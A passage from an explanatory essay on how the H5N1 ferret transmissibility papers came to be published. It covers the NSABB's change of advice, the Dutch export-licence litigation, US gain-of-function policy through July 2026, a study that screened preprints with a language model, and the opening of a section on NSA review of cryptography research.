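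When Keim testified to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs the next day, he agreed that the witness list was biased, since the main speakers were researchers who wanted their work published. He did not think this had done much harm, because scientists are used to questioning each other's claims.

He was less comfortable about the intelligence briefing. Most members were academics who "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith," he said, because the supporting evidence was classified at a higher level than the briefing. He thought the briefing had greatly affected their decisions. Fauci disagreed with Osterholm's criticism of it and told the senators that he trusted the Director of National Intelligence to tell officials what they needed to know. But the members could not see the evidence, so the scientific training that helped them judge Fouchier's claims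 was of little use for checking the intelligence assessment.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2. Fouchier's paper needed further scientific review and a Dutch export license before it appeared in *Science* in June. The blog emptywheel (2012) reported its publication on June 22.

### Why the board changed its advice

The board reversed itself largely because redaction was no longer an option. Berns, the molecular geneticist on the board, told *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work." After the vote, Keim and several other members told Scientific American that they would still have preferred to publish the papers with controlled access to some of the data, so at least some of the majority were probably voting for their second choice. The board's plea for a controlled-access system also suggests that the members still believed in the idea.

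Ebright, the longtime critic of the research, also thought the decision was a practical one, but for a different reason. Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that he said much of the information was already public and the rest would probably leak. The board did not give this as a reason.

Practical obstacles led the members to give up on redaction, and concern about sharing viruses helps explain why most of them preferred full publication to none. Indonesia, which had a serious H5N1 problem, had stopped sending samples to WHO in 2007 in a dispute over access to vaccines, and the 2011 agreement was meant to prevent a repeat. According to Scientific American, redaction sounded like withholding to officials in countries like Indonesia. In his written testimony, Keim said the classified briefing had left many members with the impression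 that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse and that not publishing would probably have bad political consequences. When a senator asked what those consequences were, Keim pointed to fragile international agreements on flu.

There is therefore good evidence that this argument influenced the board. It is harder to tell whether the argument was right, because the intelligence assessment was secret. The government also had a diplomatic interest in publication, which gave it a reason to stress the disadvantages of withholding.

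The members would have been much less likely to accept full publication if they had still thought Fouchier's virus was both highly lethal and airborne. Fouchier said there had been "a misconception within the NSABB" about this, and that his original manuscript had contained the correct information but had not presented it clearly enough. The majority accepted this correction in March. But the seven members who spoke to *Science* had not changed their minds when they first heard it, and six members still rejected it after two days of discussion. Relman said he had seen nothing new to convince him that Fouchier's virus was any less virulent than the wild strain.

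This explanation works even less well for Kawaoka's paper. In their January article, the members had attributed high pathogenicity to only one of the viruses, and that same month Kawaoka had stressed in *Nature* that his virus did not kill ferrets. The members had still voted unanimously against publishing his paper in full, and in March they voted unanimously for full publication. Something besides the correction about lethality must have changed their minds. Kawaoka thought they had come to understand the public health value of his work better. Data on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild or the loss of redaction as an option could also have persuaded them.

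The changes to the manuscripts also mattered, mostly because they made the existing results clearer. Keim told reporters he suspected the board would have voted against the papers if they had come back unchanged. According to Yong, the revisions rephrased the papers without adding new experimental data, and *Science* gave Fouchier more space to explain the benefits. The revised papers described the risk more clearly and made a stronger case for the benefits, but they still contained the dangerous details, so the rewording did little to address the original worry if it was that someone could follow the methods.

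Keim also told reporters that his own view of the two papers had always depended on what experiment might come next. The new US policy, released on the first day of the meeting, was meant to catch such experiments early, and he said this affected how he saw the risks and benefits. He declined to say how he had voted.

The last explanation is that NIH, which had paid for both studies, steered the board toward publishing them. NIH staff arranged the meeting, the main speakers favored publication, and the NIH director told members that controlled access could not be ready in time. Many members also relied on NIH for research money. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan who favored publishing both papers, was asked whether members might fear voting against their funder. "I'd be lying if I didn't say that that thought crossed my mind," he told Scientific American, though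 he said he had followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea of retaliation by his institute "preposterous."

The evidence that NIH sought this result is weak. NIH had supported redaction in December, and in Geneva Fauci had declined to endorse full publication. The Geneva group had independently concluded that controlled access was unworkable for these papers, and the intelligence briefers came from outside NIH. Osterholm himself voted to publish Kawaoka's paper.

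NIH's role was a problem even if the agency did not intend a particular result. It had funded the research, and it also chose most of what the board heard and told the board which options were realistic. No one can know whether a more balanced agenda would have changed the outcome, but the vote on Fouchier's paper was 12 to 6, so three members switching sides would have produced a tie.

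## The Dutch export license

When the US government accepted its board's advice on April 20, 2012, Fouchier still had no permission from his own government to send the revised paper to *Science*. Dutch officials held that the manuscript was a controlled export and that he needed a license to send it to the United States. Unlike the American board, which could only advise him, the Dutch government could prosecute him. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) gives the maximum penalty as six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. No European government had ever required a scientist to get an export permit before submitting a manuscript to an international journal.

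### How a manuscript became an export

The Dutch government relied on a 2009 European Union regulation on "dual-use items," meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Anyone sending a listed item out of the EU needed permission from a national government. The list included highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses and the "technology" for them, meaning specific information necessary to develop, produce or use them. Emailing such information abroad counted as exporting it. The Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological technology, had agreed in 2002 to control information as well as goods. Enemark points out that controlling information matters more as genetic engineering improves, because a scientist can increasingly obtain a virus by following a written technique instead of waiting for a sample.

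Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for export licenses, defended this reading to members of the lower house of the Dutch parliament on March 8, 2012 (transcript in Tweede Kamer, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, 2012). Bleker said that *Science* was an American journal, so publishing there meant exporting the technology. For the time being, he would also treat publication in a Dutch or other European journal as an export, since people outside Europe would read it. He admitted that this last point was debatable and that the colleagues he had consulted, including Germans and Britons, were divided on it. One member of parliament replied that on this reasoning Fouchier would need a license to publish in the *Barneveldse Krant*, a local newspaper.

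Bleker said officials would look at who would receive the information and what they would use it for. They would then weigh security, the risk of the information reaching the wrong people, scientific freedom and public health.

The government had already issued one license, for the WHO meeting in Geneva that February. It allowed the researchers to share the details with 19 people, identified by name and job. The researchers had to take back any information they handed out, and a Dutch official supervised the meeting. So the Netherlands had used export law to set up controlled access on a very small scale while the US government was still looking for a way to do it.

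### The exemption for basic research

The regulation exempted information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research." The second exemption covers work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective." Charatsis's *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* traces this wording to an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development manual on research statistics. Statisticians use the definition to categorize research spending. Charatsis thinks it is too general to help officials decide which papers need a license.

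The American exemption for fundamental research depends mainly on whether scientists ordinarily publish results of that kind, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The European exemption depends on the researchers' aims, which are easier to dispute.

In April 2012 a ministry spokeswoman said that officials had analyzed the law in detail and concluded that the exemption did not apply. The government later conceded in court that the overall aim of the work might be general and fundamental, but argued that the individual stages of the experiments had practical objectives.

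Fouchier called the study basic research but also said it would help with surveillance, vaccines and antiviral drugs, as CIDRAP News reported in *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). These benefits had helped persuade the US board to support publication, but stressing them made it harder for him to argue that his work had no practical aim.

### The license of April 2012

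On April 17, *Nature*'s news site reported that Fouchier would submit the revised paper without a license. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said. He believed that once *Science* had the paper, the Dutch government could not stop publication, because the US First Amendment protected the journal's right to print it. But *Science*'s editor-in-chief, Bruce Alberts, had already said the journal would consult closely with the Dutch government, according to CIDRAP News.

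On April 23 Dutch officials met in The Hague with scientists and security experts from several countries to discuss the risks and benefits of publication. Fouchier applied for a license the next day, under protest. The government granted it on April 27, without restrictions or conditions. He also got permission to publish a companion paper on how likely a similar virus was to arise in nature.

A ministry spokesman had said before the meeting that the American board's opinion would carry weight but that the Netherlands would decide for itself. In a short letter to parliament, Bleker (2012), in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, named only two things he had taken into account: the board's favorable advice and the US government's decision to follow it. A public statement that Enemark quotes also mentioned scientific freedom, health, safety and the views of Dutch and foreign experts. Enemark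 found it unclear exactly how officials had decided. They may have weighed the evidence independently, but they reached the same conclusion as the Americans and announced the license a week after the American decision.

### The court cases

Erasmus Medical Center got the license but objected to having needed one. The government rejected its objection in December 2012, and the dispute went to the District Court of Noord-Holland, in Haarlem.

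Fouchier's side argued that both exemptions applied. They said the work was basic research because it aimed to discover the genetic principles behind airborne spread. They also said it was in the public domain, because other scientists had published the techniques since 2000 and had identified the relevant mutations after earlier pandemics. The government replied that known methods could still produce new results, and that the journal would not have accepted the papers if they had contained nothing new.

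The court sided with the government on September 20, 2013. It held that judges should read the regulation's exemptions narrowly because its main purpose was to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It found that the work was not in the public domain because the researchers had made choices that led to new results. The court also called making H5N1 airborne "a practical goal" and said scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic, as CIDRAP News reported in *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013). The judges thought that letting scientists decide would undermine the Netherlands' duty under a 2004 UN Security Council resolution to prevent the spread of biological weapons.

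The ruling on the public-domain exemption is fairly convincing. Enemark makes the related point that a paper gathers scattered information into one clear account, a task that can otherwise take a lot of time and skill. So a paper can make misuse easier even if an expert could have found every piece of it elsewhere.

The ruling on basic research is less convincing. A researcher has to try to make a virus airborne to find out whether it can become airborne. If that counts as a practical goal, most laboratory experiments have one, and the exemption covers little besides theory and observation. The judges had a better argument when they said that scientists should not classify their own work, since a scientist who wants to publish has an interest in the answer. But that is only a reason to have someone else apply the definition, and it leaves "practical" undefined.

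The court accepted that licensing could delay publication or restrict access to some findings, but gave priority to preventing the spread of weapons. It dismissed as hypothetical the complaint that no other EU country would have required a license. Bleker's remarks to parliament suggest that the complaint had some basis, although the disagreement he described seems to have been about publishing in European journals.

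Fouchier appealed, and in mid-2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam threw out the whole case and annulled the 2013 judgment. It reasoned that he had received an unrestricted license, had lost nothing except legal fees, and could gain nothing from a ruling in his favor. It said he could not ask a court to settle the question just because it might matter in future cases. In its view, the government should not have considered the original objection, and the district court should not have heard the case.

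This left no valid ruling on whether the research was basic or whether the regulation covered the manuscript. In August 2015, at a meeting on the international treaty that bans biological weapons, the Dutch government presented the litigation as a vindication of its approach, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). That same month, van der Bruggen (2015) wrote in *Gain-of-Function Debate* that the legal basis for licensing such publications was still unclear. In a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer, ministers told parliament that the ruling left the export control system in place. That was correct, but only because the appeal court had not examined how the system applied to scientific papers.

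The appeal court's reasoning also makes the question hard to settle, because a scientist who gets an unrestricted license has no case. A court would probably reach the issue only if the government refused a license, attached conditions to one, or prosecuted someone for publishing without one. As long as the government grants every application in full, it can keep requiring licenses without defending the requirement in court.

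### One paper and several authorities

The United States had funded Fouchier's work in a Dutch laboratory, and an American journal wanted to publish it. The NIH contract gave the United States some control over the laboratory. The Dutch justice minister told parliament that American inspectors had checked its safety and security in February 2011 and March 2012. But the US government had no comparable control over the paper. WHO's expert group favored full publication but could not order anyone to publish or to wait.

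The Netherlands had legal power over Fouchier but no expert board to advise it on using that power. The health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament she was uncomfortable relying on the American board just because the Netherlands had no equivalent. Members of parliament disagreed about which outside experts to trust. One was inclined to follow the American board, which still favored redaction, and distrusted the WHO group because it had so many virologists and so few security experts. Another preferred the WHO group's advice and thought the Americans were too nervous about viruses. Responsibility within the Dutch government was also unclear. Six members of the government had signed a letter to parliament about the research, and one member of parliament complained that sharing responsibility among all six left nobody responsible.

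The license requirement had much more legal force than the American board's advice, but it applied only to Fouchier, not to Kawaoka in Wisconsin. It also gave the Dutch government no direct power over *Science*. According to Charatsis, Dutch officials treated Fouchier as the exporter because an author can withdraw an article at any time before publication. That probably gave the officials more influence over *Science* than Fouchier suggested, since a journal would be reluctant to print a paper against its author's wishes.

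The license requirement came too late to keep the details of the research in the EU. Fouchier had sent *Science* the original manuscript in 2011, before the Dutch government asked for a license, and the American board's members had read it. Refusing the license in April 2012 could still have kept the details from the public.

The two governments agreed in the end, so the effect of a disagreement was never tested. If the United States had kept asking for redaction and the Netherlands had granted the license, *Science* could legally have printed the full paper. If the United States had supported publication and the Netherlands had refused the license, Fouchier would have had to choose between withdrawing the paper and risking prosecution.

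### Whether export law is a good way to control publication

The best argument for using export law is that it already exists and has legal force. It would be odd to require a license to ship a dangerous virus but not to send instructions for making it. A license requirement is not necessarily a ban. Charatsis thinks the Dutch government may have used it mainly to delay publication while it assessed the risks, and that the requirement also made the scientists more aware of how others might misuse their work. Unlike the American board's advice, the license came from an elected government whose members had to answer questions in parliament.

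Officials designed the export rules for goods, which normally have an identifiable buyer, whereas a published paper has no single recipient for officials to check. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, told CIDRAP News that applying the rules to a manuscript seemed "a big departure" from their purpose. It is also unclear who needs the license. An editor who sends a manuscript to reviewers in other countries may be exporting it too, and Charatsis notes that a single paper might therefore need several licenses.

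The workload could be heavy. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year with information on listed pathogens, and most of these are presumably harmless. The list can also leave out dangerous pathogens. In 2013 Fouchier was planning experiments on H7N9, a bird flu strain that had recently killed 43 people in China. He said the court's ruling didn't affect that work because H7N9 wasn't on the list.

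Enemark's main objection is that a government reviewing a paper for publication could only approve it in full or refuse it. He proposes a license for "targeted export," which would let the authors send the complete findings to selected recipients. The Geneva license shows that Dutch officials could already do something like this for a meeting. Doing it for laboratories around the world would raise the same problems that defeated controlled access in the United States. Enemark concedes that targeted export would probably help scientists' careers less than a journal article would.

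The Dutch government acknowledged that licensing comes too late. In an October letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2015), two members of the government wrote that an export license was the only legal way to prevent publication but became relevant only at the end of a project. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had recommended a national biosecurity committee that could assess research much earlier. It had also warned that a fixed list of pathogens was not enough to identify risky work, because the likelihood and consequences of misuse depend on the circumstances.

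The government agreed about the list and the need for earlier assessment, but saw no added value in a new committee. It preferred to rely on researchers, their institutions' safety officers and an existing biosecurity office. It said scientists could ask the foreign ministry for an early opinion, but the plan did not require them to.

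## What became of the board and its rules, 2012 to 2026

The Dutch government left early checks on risky research largely to scientists and their institutions, while the US government made them a condition of its grants. From March 2012, the US government issued successive sets of rules, each mainly covering experiments for which researchers sought federal funding. None created a new power to stop the publication of a finished paper. The NSABB continued after the ferret dispute, but its best-known later work was advising on these rules.

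### Reviewing projects instead of papers

The policy of March 2012 required funding agencies to search their grants and contracts for dual-use research of concern. The search covered certain kinds of experiments on any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, and agencies had to work out with the researchers how to reduce the risks. In February 2013, soon after flu researchers ended their voluntary pause, the health department added a special review for proposals to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. A September 2014 policy required universities and other institutions to set up committees to do the first check for dual-use research of concern.

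Between late 2017 and mid-2024, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins listed in these rules, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Someone had to check each of them, though most may have been harmless. In December 2024, the health department's agencies told the White House, but not the public, which risks their reviews had identified.

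The board drafted a report on restricted communication of H5N1 research, the problem that had prevented controlled access in 2012. Later policies did not create the system its members had asked for. In July 2014, NIH replaced 11 members. It described this as ordinary turnover, and the departing members had served for many years. But they had been through the ferret dispute, so the board lost much of its experience with contested manuscripts.

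### The funding pause and the secret reviewers

That October, after a summer of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for gain-of-function research that might make flu viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more transmissible or more harmful. Francis Collins, still the NIH director, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for ten of them. Even with the exceptions, the pause stopped far more research than the board's advice had.

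The government asked the board to help decide what should follow the pause. In 2016 the board proposed the category "gain-of-function research of concern" for the small subset of experiments that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. The health department adopted a similar idea in December 2017, when it ended the pause. Under its new framework, a group inside the department would review any proposal before the funding decision if it was likely to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential.

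By July 2025, NIH had referred only four projects to this group, according to GAO. Researchers changed three of them or removed parts to make them acceptable, and the fourth got no funding. It is hard to tell whether four referrals in more than seven years is too few. A committee at NIAID screened proposals first, and researchers could avoid the department's review by changing or dropping the risky part. The prospect of review may have discouraged experiments that were never referred, but officials may also have missed proposals they should have referred. In 2023 GAO urged the department to adopt standard terms so that officials would identify such proposals consistently, and by December 2025 the department had not done so.

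Outsiders could not judge the reviews because the department did not name the reviewers. The group's approval of flu experiments from both Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories became public in early 2019. Thomas Inglesby, who had opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in 2012, and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch complained in the *Washington Post* that the government was keeping its deliberations secret. In 2023 GAO recommended that the department disclose the group's composition and expertise, but the department had not done so by December 2025.

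The new system was less open than the board, whose members had explained their advice and aired their disagreements in public. Nobody outside the government could tell whether the department's reviewers had disagreed about the flu experiments they approved.

### A new policy that the president replaced at once

In January 2023 the board recommended much broader oversight. Its members wanted the department to review experiments on pathogens less transmissible or less virulent than those the 2017 framework covered. They also wanted to end that framework's blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, and to extend the rules on dual-use research far beyond the 15 listed pathogens and toxins.

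The White House adopted much of this in a May 2024 policy that combined the rules on dual-use research with those on potential pandemic pathogens. Scientists would identify their own risky proposals, their institutions would review them, and the funding agency would decide. The most dangerous projects would also need department-level review. In January 2025, NIH published its plans for carrying out the policy, which was due to take effect on May 6.

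On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the existing policy. The order told agencies to stop paying for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain foreign countries, to suspend other such research, and to wait for a new policy, which was due in 120 days. NIH carried out the order through a notice of June 18, its *Implementation Update*. According to a University of Maine summary, NIH would terminate support for such projects in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight and suspend the rest.

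The new policy took more than 14 months. Some 40 projects stayed on hold during that time, and about half of them concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause the kind of sudden pandemic that critics of the ferret studies feared.

### The July 2026 policy

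The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20 and was released on July 28. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy itself prohibits federal funding for this research. According to a footnote, stopping all such work by Americans would take a new law.

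The ban has a two-part test. Research fails it if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences." The outcomes are:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror organisms," hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
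- making it resist treatments or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

Earlier rules applied mostly to listed pathogens, whereas the new test applies to any microbe or toxin that can cause harm. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a shift from a list to the potential consequences of the research. The Royal Netherlands Academy had recommended something similar to the Dutch government. The new test is harder to apply, because researchers can quickly check a list but must judge whether their work could have "significant negative societal consequences." The policy includes among these consequences an "information hazard," meaning harm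 that comes from knowledge itself, so the fear that led the board to recommend redaction in 2011 can now count against a grant proposal.

The policy is also unclear about how much an experiment's benefits matter. Its introduction describes research so dangerous that nobody should do it "in any circumstance." But according to a footnote to the definition, readers should weigh the possible benefit of developing vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. Two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same proposal, depending on which passage they took more seriously.

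The policy bars agencies from funding life-science work in "countries of concern" or by people and institutions on a government list. In other countries whose oversight falls short of US standards, agencies may fund research that could pose a threat only after assessing the risk and the institution's ability to supervise the work. Purely computational biology remains eligible for funding unless it involves someone on the list. The White House will instead convene a group to monitor research that combines biology and AI (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

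### Who reviews the research, and what happens to violators

Before applying for money, researchers must determine whether their work could lead to one of the seven outcomes and confirm their answer in writing. If the work could, a committee at their institution helps them weigh the risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. A designated official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.

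If an agency wants to fund such a project, it sends the proposal to a new independent review body. The body's main task is to make sure the experiment does not fall under the ban, recommending changes if necessary. It should normally finish within 90 days, or within 30 in a public health emergency or when the research is critical to national security. Each year, it can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers said the rules did not apply to them.

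The funding agencies set up this body, and government officials will sit on it alongside outside experts, so it is less independent than the US government's description of it as an "independent third-party" reviewer suggests. Like the NSABB, it makes recommendations. An agency may fund a project of this kind only after the body has reviewed it and made a recommendation, which gives the body more influence than the board had over journals. The policy does not specify what happens if the agency disagrees.

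The body addresses some of the complaints about secrecy. It must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish an annual report on its recommendations. It can leave out information that would compromise security or commercial secrets. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies will also be able to contribute information, so members may still have to rely on assessments they cannot check, as the board did in 2012.

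A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Institutions must also agree that compliance is material to the government's payment decisions under the False Claims Act, so a false statement could lead to a lawsuit. If a project unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, a rule that covers surprises like the Australian mousepox result.

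The policy requires much less of journals. Editors "could consider" stricter review for risky manuscripts, and journals should consider setting up procedures for it. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions and any limits on communication that came with their grant. A funded project's risk plan can include controls on sharing information, such as warning journals before submission. Institutions are also to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. An agency could therefore use a grant to restrict what researchers publish. But ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, that the policy is not meant to impede publication.

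### Whether the policy would have barred the ferret studies

The policy does not mention the ferret studies, but it would almost certainly have barred the US government from funding them. Both groups set out to learn whether a bird flu virus could become transmissible between mammals, which matches the policy's outcomes on transmissibility and host range. The ban covers research that "seeks" such an outcome, so it would not matter that nobody knew in advance whether the experiments would work. The uncontrolled spread of a new flu virus is also close to the policy's example of a serious consequence for society.

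The argument that Kawaoka's hybrid virus was mild helped him in 2012 but would help less now, because the 2026 test does not require a virus to be highly lethal. The proposal's best chance would have been the footnote about weighing benefits, since both groups said their findings would help with vaccines. The 2005 reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus would also have fallen under the ban on recreating extinct agents.

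Fouchier might still have done the experiment with Dutch or private money. The US government could then have threatened his laboratory's other American grants, because institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report risky work they do with other money. But the policy bars only the funding. *Science* could still have published the paper, and only the Dutch government would have had legal power over Fouchier.

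### Critics who find it too strict and too loose

Most early criticism was that the policy is too strict. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said that shutting down the policy's broad categories of research would hamper the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was intended to discourage all infectious disease research, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

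Her fear is plausible even though the ban has exceptions. Scientists who wrongly judge a proposal harmless could lose funding for five years, and they can avoid that risk by staying away from the subject. Huxiu reported that the suspensions had already halted some antibody research with no direct connection to modifying a pathogen. If cautious universities interpret the policy the same way, it will stop useful work that the ban was not meant to cover.

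Lipsitch, now at Stanford, has long wanted tighter controls, but he was not satisfied with the policy either. He told a reporter, in a story excerpted by SEJ, that the ways it could be implemented "range from too permissive to too restrictive." Its vague wording would scare off cautious researchers, and those who want to go ahead can exploit it. The policy also encourages laboratories that take no federal money to follow similar procedures but does not require them to.

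Some members of Congress want a more powerful reviewer. Senator Rand Paul's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would establish a Life Sciences Research Security Board. According to GAO, this bill and a companion bill in the House would create an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk research. That approval power would go further than the 2026 policy, under which the new body recommends and the agency decides. A Senate committee sent the bill to the full Senate in September 2025.

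The evidence on what the country gains or loses from a ban is thin. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge, but the experts split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. The articles GAO reviewed also disagreed about the benefits. Several credited the ferret studies with showing that bird flu could become airborne between mammals, while one argued that earlier, similar bird flu experiments had not led directly to any approved vaccine or drug. Specialists still disagree about how large the benefits of publishing were, fourteen years after the board weighed them.

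The evidence of harm is no firmer. None of the articles identified an accident or outbreak that definitely came from this research. One expert was convinced that the research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and another thought a laboratory accident was one of several plausible explanations. A ban can still make sense when the worst case is a pandemic, but its supporters have to argue from what might happen, as the board did in December 2011.

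### What agencies have done since July

The policy set a deadline of October 18, 2026, for the new review body and November 17 for guidance to institutions and the list of foreign entities of concern. Its introduction, however, gives agencies until January 2027 to issue their guidance, so the timetable is unclear. NIH published its first notice on the policy, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on July 28. NIH told researchers that projects it had already paused would stay paused until its own rules were in place.

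Those rules were slow to appear. Harvard Medical School was still telling institutions to watch for guidance on the policy in *Immediate*, its running list of regulatory changes for researchers, which included NIH notices up to November 16. By then NIH had issued guidance on a different subject, buying synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. In August it had also proposed broader laboratory safety rules in its *Request for Comment* (2026), and public comments closed in October. Until the guidance and the review body are in place, the suspension remains the main control, and researchers with a borderline project cannot get the review that might clear it.

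NIH has also used its funding to restrict research in other ways. In October 2026 it revived a network for studying emerging diseases but barred its scientists from looking for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's purpose. The ban keeps the network's money from funding this work, so it takes effect before there is a manuscript to review.

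### The board in 2026

In January 2026 GAO still described the NSABB as a federal committee that advises on the safety and security of biomedical research. The July policy does not mention the board, and the new review body will handle the difficult cases. It is unclear how active the NSABB still is, or whether it has reviewed any manuscripts since 2012. Its major reports of 2016 and 2023 were about which experiments the government should pay for and how to supervise them.

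The board did better at advising on rules than at reviewing papers. Officials used its 2016 work to design the 2017 framework and included much of its 2023 advice in the 2024 policy. Donald Kennedy of *Science* had wanted close to this role for it in 2005. But the government took more than a year to act on each report, and then abandoned the 2024 policy a day before it was due to take effect.

### What reaches the public without journal review

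Even a powerful board would now have trouble controlling publication through journals. In 2011 the board could ask two editors to hold the ferret papers, but an author today can post a full manuscript before sending it to a journal. Biologists often post preprints, papers that no journal has reviewed yet, on a server called bioRxiv.

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much risky material appears in preprints. They collected 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for terms from US policy and an international export control list. The search matched 2,361 preprints, and they kept the 1,000 most recent. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 language model then scored each abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work might make a pathogen more harmful. The researchers ran the scoring three times and flagged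 any preprint that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

The researchers flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints. Of these, 114 met a criterion for dual-use research of concern and 142 met one for pathogens with pandemic potential, with 56 in both groups. The 23% figure can mislead, because the researchers had already filtered out more than 95% of the preprints. If the same share held for all 2,361 that remained, about 550 would qualify, which is roughly 1% of the original collection but still a lot for a human board to read.

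The scores are too rough to show how many of those papers are dangerous. When the team scored the same 1,000 preprints with another OpenAI model, the average score fell from 1.16 to 0.19. GPT-4.1's scores also varied from one run to the next. Their consistency fell short of the usual standard for reliable conclusions on all 17 criteria, and of the lower standard for exploratory work on nine. Human experts did not check the scores on a large scale. As a sanity test, the researchers scored 500 random biology preprints that the keyword search had rejected, and these averaged close to zero. So the method can tell pathogen research from other biology, which is much easier than telling dangerous pathogen research from useful work.

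Abstracts are also a poor guide to what an attacker could use. They mostly contain general conclusions, which the board was willing to see published in 2011, so it might have allowed many of the flagged abstracts. The concern is the full papers, which the team did not examine. Sharma and colleagues favor open summaries with controlled access to high-risk methods, which is close to what the board recommended. Their survey gives a reason to screen preprints but does not show how to decide who should have access to those methods.

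### Learning or politics

Since 2012 the US government has moved its control from the finished paper to the grant. Much of this looks like learning, since the Fink committee, the board and Paul Keim had all called for earlier review, and presidents of both parties then kept the approach. Several parts of the 2026 policy fix known faults in earlier rules, such as anonymous reviewers, a short list of pathogens and the lack of a rule for unexpected results.

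Officials turned to grants partly for convenience, since the government can attach conditions to its own money but had no good legal way to control a journal. They might have done so even if nobody had studied what went wrong in 2011. Earlier review alone would not have prevented the ferret studies, because NIAID had funded both groups to look for the very changes that later caused alarm. The 2026 policy differs from its predecessors mainly in taking away the funder's freedom to approve such work.

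That step from review to prohibition owes more to politics than to experience. The president ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy before anyone had worked under it, so officials had no record of how it performed. GAO published its audit of the older system nine months after the order and recommended more openness about risk reviews, not a ban. The order followed years of argument over whether a laboratory accident had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Even the possibility of such an accident is a fair reason for more caution, but it does not explain why a ban would work better than a review process that had barely started.

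The change also left the policy without an outside body to do the job that the NSABB did in 2011. If a federally funded experiment unexpectedly produces something dangerous, the researchers must now stop and report it within a day. Their institution is supposed to avoid releasing information that threatens national security, and a journal may decide to review the manuscript more closely.

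## Review of codebreaking research, in the 1980s and at AI companies in 2026

The health department had to ask outside scientists whether the ferret papers were dangerous, but the US government has its own experts in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, has twice tried to see other people's cryptography research before the public does. The first attempt was a voluntary arrangement with university researchers that began in 1981. The second became public in December 2026 and concerns AI companies whose unreleased models had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

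### The disputes of 1977 to 1980

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious cryptography, and they did it in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears every message between them. The next year three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised a practical system based on related ideas. Banks and businesses were starting to send data between computers and needed this kind of protection. The NSA worried that foreign governments would use the research to strengthen their own codes, or to find weaknesses in American ones.

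The first public clash came in July 1977, when Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, that speakers at its upcoming conference might break arms export law if they discussed cryptography in front of foreigners. The NSA said Meyer had acted on his own. Hellman still spoke at the conference, but on the advice of Stanford's lawyers he presented his graduate students' work himself, because the university could more easily defend a professor in court.

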